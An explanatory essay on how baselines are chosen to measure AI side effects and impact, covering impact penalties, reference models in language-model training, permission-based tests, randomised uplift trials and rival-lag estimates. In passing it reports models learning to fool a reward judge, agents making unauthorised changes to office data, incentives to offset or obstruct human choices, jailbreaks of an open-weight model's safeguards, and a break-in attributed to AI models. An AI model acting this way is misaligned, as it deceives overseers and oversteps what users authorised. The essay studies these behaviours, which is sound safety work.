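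The inaction baseline can fail in the same way if the AI takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. Designers could instead use a baseline policy they know to be safe, such as following the road, but they would need expert knowledge to write one for each task. Lindner and colleagues describe the general problem as open.

Some environments are so chaotic that any action changes them completely. A robot that crosses a field disturbs the air slightly, and weeks later the weather may be quite different from what it would have been. If λ, the weight on the penalty for departing from the baseline, is large, the robot stands still. If λ is small enough to let the robot move, the robot can also do serious damage with little added penalty, because a hurricane may be penalized no more than an ordinary change in the weather.

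Better prediction makes this worse. The operator of Turner's friendly AI could ignore the tiny chance of setting off a bomb, but an AI that could trace the detailed consequences of its actions would predict a large, definite change from each one. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested describing the world more coarsely, so that an AI forecasting a shop's sales, for instance, would not model each customer. Lindner and colleagues replied that even a coarse description would include differences in the weather, and that an advanced AI might replace its designers' description with a more detailed one.

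### From one robot to a whole society

The robots' baselines resemble those in the dispute between Turner and Collman. The starting state is a fixed historical baseline. The baseline of inaction since the start is close to the one in which the AI is not deployed. The stepwise baseline is like one that developers reset at each deployment.

Interference is the problem that applies most directly to an AI trained this way. An AI trained to keep the world close to the early 21st century would lose points for every change since then, whoever caused it, and would have a reason to stop people from making more. An AI trained to satisfy Turner's inequality could accept improvements, because the inequality counts only losses. But people often make choices that put some goal permanently out of reach, and the AI would have a reason to prevent those choices.

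Offsetting is a risk with deployed AIs too. If an AI stays off, people go on suffering from diseases it could have cured. An AI penalized for every difference from that world has a reason to bring a disease back once it has collected its reward for the cure. Penalizing only losses doesn't always prevent this. Some of the robots that put the vase back were penalized only for losses, but rescuing the vase had made a few other states slower to reach, which counted as a loss. In a whole society, nearly every benefit involves a loss for somebody. Collman argues that a non-obstructive AI might lock in people's mistakes, which would be another way of acting to match its comparison world.

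The stepwise baseline matches a baseline that moves with each deployment less exactly. Both include earlier damage, so nobody has a reason to repair it. But a robot that does a little damage 35 times loses points 35 times, whereas companies that each stay within a 2% tolerance are not penalized. Small losses compound unnoticed only when a moving baseline is combined with a tolerance that resets each time.

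The replacement baseline has no counterpart here, since none of these simulated worlds contains a rival who will break the vase if the robot doesn't. The analogy also depends on whether anyone responds to the baseline, as a company can by timing its releases to suit a rule it knows in advance. The simulations are therefore a better guide to standards that companies are trying to meet than to judgments made after the event, which can't change what the AI did.

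Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use a baseline to grade an AI, which doesn't give the AI a reason to offset anything. They start from the world as it is when the AI becomes available. An AI is *detrimental* if people can expect less with it than if nobody deployed any AI. A robot that knocks over a vase is detrimental but hardly catastrophic, so they add a lower reference point, the *orthogonal value*, which is the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. How bad the AI is depends on how far it drags people from the baseline towards that point:

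$$\frac{V_{\text{no AI}} - V_{\text{AI}}}{V_{\text{no AI}} - V_{\text{orthogonal}}}$$

If the baseline is 100 and the orthogonal value is 20, an AI that leaves people at 98 has undone 2.5% of the 80-point difference, and one that leaves them at 30 has undone 87.5%. Unlike the 98% tolerance, these fractions don't depend on where the scale's zero is set.

### Other ways of doing nothing

The stepwise baseline is still in use. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) used it in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* because it does not penalize doing nothing and penalizes no action twice. They based their grid worlds on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a vat to save a child who has fallen into it. Their AI earns a reward for reaching a goal quickly, and it can smash any vats in its way. The table compares a world with an empty vat and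 a world with a person trapped in one.

| What the AI's reward includes | Empty vats left intact | Trapped people rescued |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | 3.8% | 98.7% |
| The task and an impact penalty | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| The task, the penalty and a reward for helping others | 99.2% | 99.8% |

With only the task reward, the AI freed people in one world because their vat blocked the shortest path. In another world, where a rescue required a detour, it saved nobody. The impact penalty protected the vats but left people trapped, because the baseline is what happens when the AI does nothing, and in that case they stay trapped. The AI rescued people reliably only when the researchers added a separate reward for improving other people's prospects, which it estimated by imagining itself in their position.

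Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, avoids the need for a safe idle action. In the single-step version, doing nothing is an imaginary move that leaves the world as it was, and the AI can't choose it. A car in the middle of a bend would be frozen in place, so the comparison world no longer includes a crash. But this amounts to a starting-state baseline that moves forward with each action, and in a world that changes by itself, such as the sushi restaurant, it could lead the AI to interfere again. Nayebi ranks the penalty above the reward for the task, but below obeying people, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth.

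In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted attainable utility preservation to language models playing text adventures. Every move in these games does something, so they used the available action with the fewest ethical violations as the baseline. In one game, with a target violation rate of 15%, the rate fell from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. They acknowledge that choosing a baseline is difficult in some settings.

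### Language models and their earlier selves

Developers also train language models to stay close to a baseline, but this baseline is an earlier version of the model, called the *reference model*. In training, a model earns reward for good answers and may lose points as its answers become less like the reference model's. Developers usually measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the probabilities the two models assign to the same text move further apart. A number β sets the strength of the penalty, as λ does for a robot.

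A penalty for moving away from the original model is useful because the reward only approximates what developers want. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a small model on school mathematics and used another small model to judge its answers. Without the penalty, the trained model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% as it learned to fool the judge. With the penalty, its accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.5%.

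Developers can keep the original model as the reference throughout, or periodically replace it with the current one. Replacing it has an exact effect on where training would end up if each round ran to its best possible result. Write π₁ for the original model's probabilities and R for the reward. Apart from a factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1, successive rounds give

$$\pi_1 \;\to\; \pi_1 e^{R/\beta} \;\to\; \pi_1 e^{2R/\beta} \;\to\; \cdots \;\to\; \pi_1 e^{iR/\beta}$$

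When each round of training uses the previous round's model as its baseline, i rounds give the same result as a single round with a penalty i times weaker, even though the penalty is equally strong in every round. For example, suppose one answer earns 1 point more than another and the penalty strength, β, is 1. Each round multiplies the odds in favour of the better-scoring answer by about 2.7, so five rounds multiply them by about 148.

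Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts and counted how often another AI system preferred the models' summaries to reference summaries. Resetting the reference model during training raised this rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for one model, and no weaker penalty with a fixed reference did as well. They think the resets led training towards answers that the reward measured more accurately. A larger model did about as well with a fixed reference (82.5%) as with resets (82.0%), and in a test of general instructions, the largest model did better with a fixed reference. A different method, which needs no reference model, gave the best results on both general instructions and mathematics. It favours solutions whose reward barely changes when the model changes slightly.

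Other developers choose the reference model according to what they want to preserve. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) recommends resetting it because the penalty otherwise comes to dominate training and the model stops improving. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a moving reference, to allow gradual progress while preventing a single large drift. *ARMOR* (2026) uses the best model so far, after staying close to the original model made performance deteriorate rapidly. By contrast, *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) keeps the original model as the reference in every round, because its penalty is meant to retain the original behaviour.

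A fixed reference doesn't guarantee safety either. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues proved that staying close to a reference model does not reliably control an advanced AI if the reference model only predicts what a trusted person would do. AI systems in 2024 were too weak to show the failure exactly, but an experiment with a language model suggested that the theory was relevant in practice.

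### Permission in place of a comparison world

Language models now send emails, edit databases and make payments, and people want to know what else they change in the process. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) still defines a side effect by comparison with doing nothing, but only counts changes to listed things, such as financial ledgers, databases and messages to other people. The change must also be one the AI can't freely and instantly reverse. The list excludes irrelevant things like the weather, but it also leaves out anything that nobody thought to include.

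A penalty can also apply only to harm done to particular people. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents do each other favours that may damage the work of an absent team. Penalising that damage reduced the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the improvement came from helping less.

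*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does not use a comparison world. It tests language models on 201 office tasks, each with a list of the changes the user has authorised, and counts every other change as a violation. If a user asks to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, cancelling the whole series is a violation, whatever would have happened to the meetings otherwise. When a request is ambiguous, the model should ask a question before it changes anything.

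Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. The rate ranged from 5.5% to 25.9% across models, and it reached 38.8% on ambiguous requests. Even when the request was clear and the model completed it, 4.1% of runs included an unauthorised change.

The list of permissions works like the default in Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm, because it records what the user is entitled to expect. It doesn't require anyone to predict what would otherwise have happened, and it still works in chaotic surroundings. But it measures disobedience rather than damage, so a harmless extra comment and a ruinous email each count as a violation. It also has the problem that the stepwise baseline has in the open-door example. A model that cancels the wrong meeting and then restores it has made two unauthorised changes, but would have made only one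 if it had left the mistake alone.

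## Whether the comparison worlds can be measured

A baseline, unlike a list of permissions, requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. The most trusted way to estimate what would happen without AI is a randomised trial, in which researchers choose at random who may use the AI. The two groups are then alike on average in other respects, so the results of the group without AI show roughly how the other group would have done without it.

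### Beginners in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with work that could be misused to make a virus. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

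The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked on their devices and network. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, and a larger share of that group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

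The range is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, and about 2,750 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise of two percentage points.

Trials are especially likely to miss an effect when the baseline is post-AI. Hong and colleagues compared several companies' models with no models at all, which is a pre-AI comparison. To measure what its next model adds, a company would have to let the control group use all the models already available, and the difference between the groups would probably be smaller. Each model in a series could add two points, and a trial of the usual size would be unlikely to detect any of these increases.

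The trial has other limits. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case, because the models and people's skill at using them are both improving. Developers had already begun to replace the tested models when the paper appeared, six months after the last session.

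### Programmers who won't work without AI

A trial also needs people willing to go without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had increasing difficulty finding programmers who were. In its first trial, in early 2025, experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and a random draw determined whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

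METR began a second trial that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who had also been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less, but both results were compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger. More developers turned the study down because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

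Leaving tasks out of a trial can hide a large effect. A developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. If AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to two hours each, the total falls from 100 hours to 68. But if the developer leaves those four out of the trial, AI will seem to save no time.

METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, and fixed tasks that participants can't choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none of them. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part.

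Researchers can still form a group without AI when the tasks are fixed, the trial is short and the participants don't already depend on AI, as Hong and colleagues did with beginners. But people who stop using AI after years differ from people who never had it. A programmer may now work more slowly without AI than she did in 2021. Taking it away from her for a month would measure what she would lose if it disappeared tomorrow, but it would overstate how much faster she has become since 2021.

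### A control group in a world full of AI

People who have never used AI can still be affected by other people's use of it. Hong's control group could read web pages that somebody had written with a chatbot. A programmer who does one task by hand still relies on software that other people wrote with AI. These indirect effects reach people with and without access to AI, so they cancel out when researchers compare the two groups. This helps isolate the effect of personal access, but a comparison of today with a world without AI should include the indirect effects.

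A trial can also miss what happens when everyone has the technology. If one job applicant in a hundred uses AI to write a better letter, that person may get more interviews, but if all hundred use it, the total number of interviews stays the same. The social media experiment found a similar difference between one person leaving a platform and everyone leaving it. Missing this effect can also make AI look more dangerous than it is, because a trial that counts how many would-be attackers succeed leaves out the defenders who might use the same models to stop them.

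Researchers can measure some of these effects by randomising whole schools or towns instead of individuals. That doesn't work for AI that changes national politics or the software everyone uses, because no comparable place remains unaffected.

### Replacing a process when nobody knows the right answer

An organisation that wants to replace one of its own procedures has an easier task, because it can run the old procedure alongside the new one. It may still be unable to tell which makes better decisions. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, give several reasons. The right answer may be unknowable, as when a court detains someone and nobody can learn what that person would have done on bail. In other cases the answer may take years to emerge or cost too much to establish. The organisation may also prefer not to collect the evidence.

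They propose estimating the new system's marginal risk, with the existing process as the baseline, without measuring the total risk of either. The result is a separate difference for each kind of risk, including risks to safety, fairness and privacy. Since nobody can observe these risks directly, testers use three kinds of indirect evidence:

- *Predictability* is how consistently a system answers when testers repeat or reword a question.
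- *Capability* covers performance on standard tests, speed and agreement with human reviewers.
- *Interaction dominance* comes from games between the systems, such as trying to change each other's conclusions.

One system beats another only if it is at least as good on every measure the testers chose and better on at least one. If the results conflict, the testers call the two incomparable. Turner's condition also demands improvement on every count, which caused trouble there, but here a conflict leads to more testing instead of a failed test.

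Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with an organisation in which two people score each application from 1 to 5, and a third steps in if their scores differ too much. The organisation wants to replace one of the first two scorers with a language model. It has no record of which past scores were right, so it treats the existing process as tolerably safe and looks at how the new process differs.

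The indirect evidence can be misleading. A reviewer who gives every application a 3 is consistent but not necessarily accurate. A model trained on past reviews may agree with human reviewers because it repeats their mistakes, and Chen and colleagues warn that agreement may then be meaningless. They also treat greater capability as a sign of both better work and more potential for harm, so a higher score does not by itself show whether risk has risen or fallen. The method is most useful for finding the applications on which the two systems disagree. The organisation can then pay experts to examine the most important of those, which is much cheaper than examining them all.

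### How long a rival would take

The replacement baseline is harder to test because it contains a system that a rival hasn't yet released. But people can estimate how far behind the rival is. If an equivalent system would arrive *m* months later anyway, deploying now changes those *m* months and whatever follows from them.

Suppose the company's system does an amount of harm *a* each month until the rival's arrives. The total is then *r* a month, whether or not the company deployed first. If the company's release also makes the rival's system arrive *k* months sooner, the extra harm from deploying is

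$$a(m-k) + rk$$

With *a* at 1, *r* at 10 and a lag of six months, deploying does 6 units of extra harm if the rival's schedule doesn't change. If the rival arrives two months sooner, deploying does 24 units. A company that counted only the harm from its own system during the gap would miss most of those 24 units.

Some effects also outlast the gap, such as deaths caused by the earlier release. And defenders can use the gap to prepare if the company gives them access before everyone else. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A shorter gap would have left them less time to do this.

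Most published estimates measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between each open-weight model's release and that of the first publicly available closed model with at least the same overall score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind when it came out in November. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American one, was 175 days behind in December.

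There are also estimates specific to cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI to assess GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Two government bodies tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, in July. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its findings in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

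| Source | Open-weight model | What the tests cover | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall ability | About 2 months |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |

The table omits Barry's figure of six to seven months because that figure measures the lag in October rather than at release. A model falls further behind every day after its release. For example, Kimi's lag had grown from 64 days to 93 by 3 December.

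Estimates differ on whether open-weight models are closer to the leaders in cybersecurity or overall. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's figures show open-weight models closer overall, with an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. The tests and models differ, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the cybersecurity scores rest on only a few tests. A company could choose a lag of two months or seven and cite a respectable source for either.

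These figures all describe how long rivals took in the past, but a company deploying today needs to know how long they will take from now. AISI warned in July that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By October, GLM-5.3 had scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, just below GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165. Rivals may also have better unreleased models, which Raschka's method can't detect. The nearest rival may be another closed developer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 171 on the same index, so neither company could claim to be months ahead of the other.

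### What a capability gap leaves out

Two models with similar abilities can have very different effects, depending on how their developers release and safeguard them. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, while Z.ai let anyone download GLM-5.3. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so their comparison deserves some caution. But AISI also reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models.

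Intentions are no easier to infer from test scores. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a help to defenders but acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once its weights were public. The claim about defenders had some support, since Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models after American models refused to help.

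*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published jointly in November by Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends more cautious capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones because developers can't withdraw open-weight models after release. Whether Z.ai's next release will follow that advice depends on the company's decisions, which can't be predicted from any measure of capability. The lag helps to estimate when a rival could deploy an equivalent system, but not how likely the rival is to do so or how that likelihood depends on the deploying company's own release.

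### Estimating what people would have wanted

Autonomy is harder to measure than attacks or working hours, whichever baseline one chooses. Attainable utility depends on how people would pursue every goal they might have, and Turner conceded that nobody can compute this for real people. We can observe how people pursue the goals they have, but not how they would pursue all the others. Even if a goal were just a list of preferences on 20 yes-or-no questions, there would be more than a million possible goals.

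Researchers therefore measure something narrower, such as changes in users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that choose what people see online. Such a system can raise engagement by changing users' tastes until they are easier to satisfy. To detect this, Carroll and colleagues compare how users' preferences change under a recommender with their *natural preference shifts*, meaning how their preferences would have changed without its influence. They approximate the natural shifts by predicting how preferences would change if the recommender chose items at random.

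The predictions come from a model trained on records of what users saw and what they chose. The distance between the two sets of preferences is

$$D = \sum_t E\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{natural}}\right]$$

Here x_t describes the item a user chooses at time t, u_t represents the user's preferences under the recommender, and the other u represents their natural preferences. Multiplying an item by a set of preferences gives the item's value to someone with those preferences. If a user comes to value a video at 9 but would naturally have valued it at 4, that video adds 5 to the distance.

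In a simulation, a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement scored 35% worse on this measure than one that considered only the next choice. The next-choice recommender scored 40% worse than one penalised for shifting preferences. The users were simulated too, so the experiment shows that the calculation can work but not how much real recommenders change people.

The comparison world also differs from one without a recommender, where people would search for things or ask their friends rather than watch videos at random. Carroll and colleagues considered a simpler alternative, comparing users with their own initial preferences. Under that fixed historical baseline, every change of mind looks suspicious. Even the natural baseline would flag someone who discovered opera through a recommender and was glad of it, and Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some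 harmless changes.

This measure captures something Turner's landscape can miss. A recommender might change which goals people pursue while leaving them just as able to pursue every goal. Attainable utility would stay the same, although many people would say they had lost some control over their lives.

### Counting the goals within reach

Other researchers have tried to measure people's power directly. An older measure, *empowerment*, is the amount of information that a person's actions can transmit to the future state of the world, so someone whose actions make no difference has none. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) notes that this is hard to calculate, so Du and colleagues (2020) instead measured how widely the final states varied when someone acted at random. That is easier to compute, but random behaviour can be a poor guide to what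 people can do on purpose. For example, someone who moves chess pieces at random will reach many different positions but rarely win.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* stays closer to attainable utility. It treats a goal as a set of states that a person might want to bring about, and estimates the chance C that the person would achieve it, with a discount for delay. Their power is then

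$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,2}$$

if we use the exponent that the paper recommends. The sum is roughly the number of goals within reach, so losing one unit of power means losing half of them. Leaving delay aside, someone who can be sure of achieving whichever of four goals she chooses has a power of 2. If an AI cut her chance of achieving each goal to 50%, the sum would fall from 4 to 1 and her power to 0. She would have no more power than someone with only one certain outcome.

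The paper's formula combines people's power into one score, giving the least powerful the most weight. With the simplest setting, two people who each have a power of 3 get a combined score of 2. If one rises to 5 and the other falls to 1, the score drops to about 0.9, even though their average power is still 3.

Comparing this score with a baseline requires calculating it twice, once with the AI and once without. Both calculations rely on models of the world and of people's behaviour. Errors that affect both worlds equally may largely cancel out, but errors about how people respond to the AI will not. The paper develops the theory and leaves large-scale estimation and testing to later work.

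A fixed historical baseline removes one of the predictions, but the records of the early 21st century were not designed for this purpose. Researchers could use records such as people's incomes, votes and working hours to reconstruct some of what people were able to do. Nobody at the time recorded how well each person would have achieved goals they didn't have.
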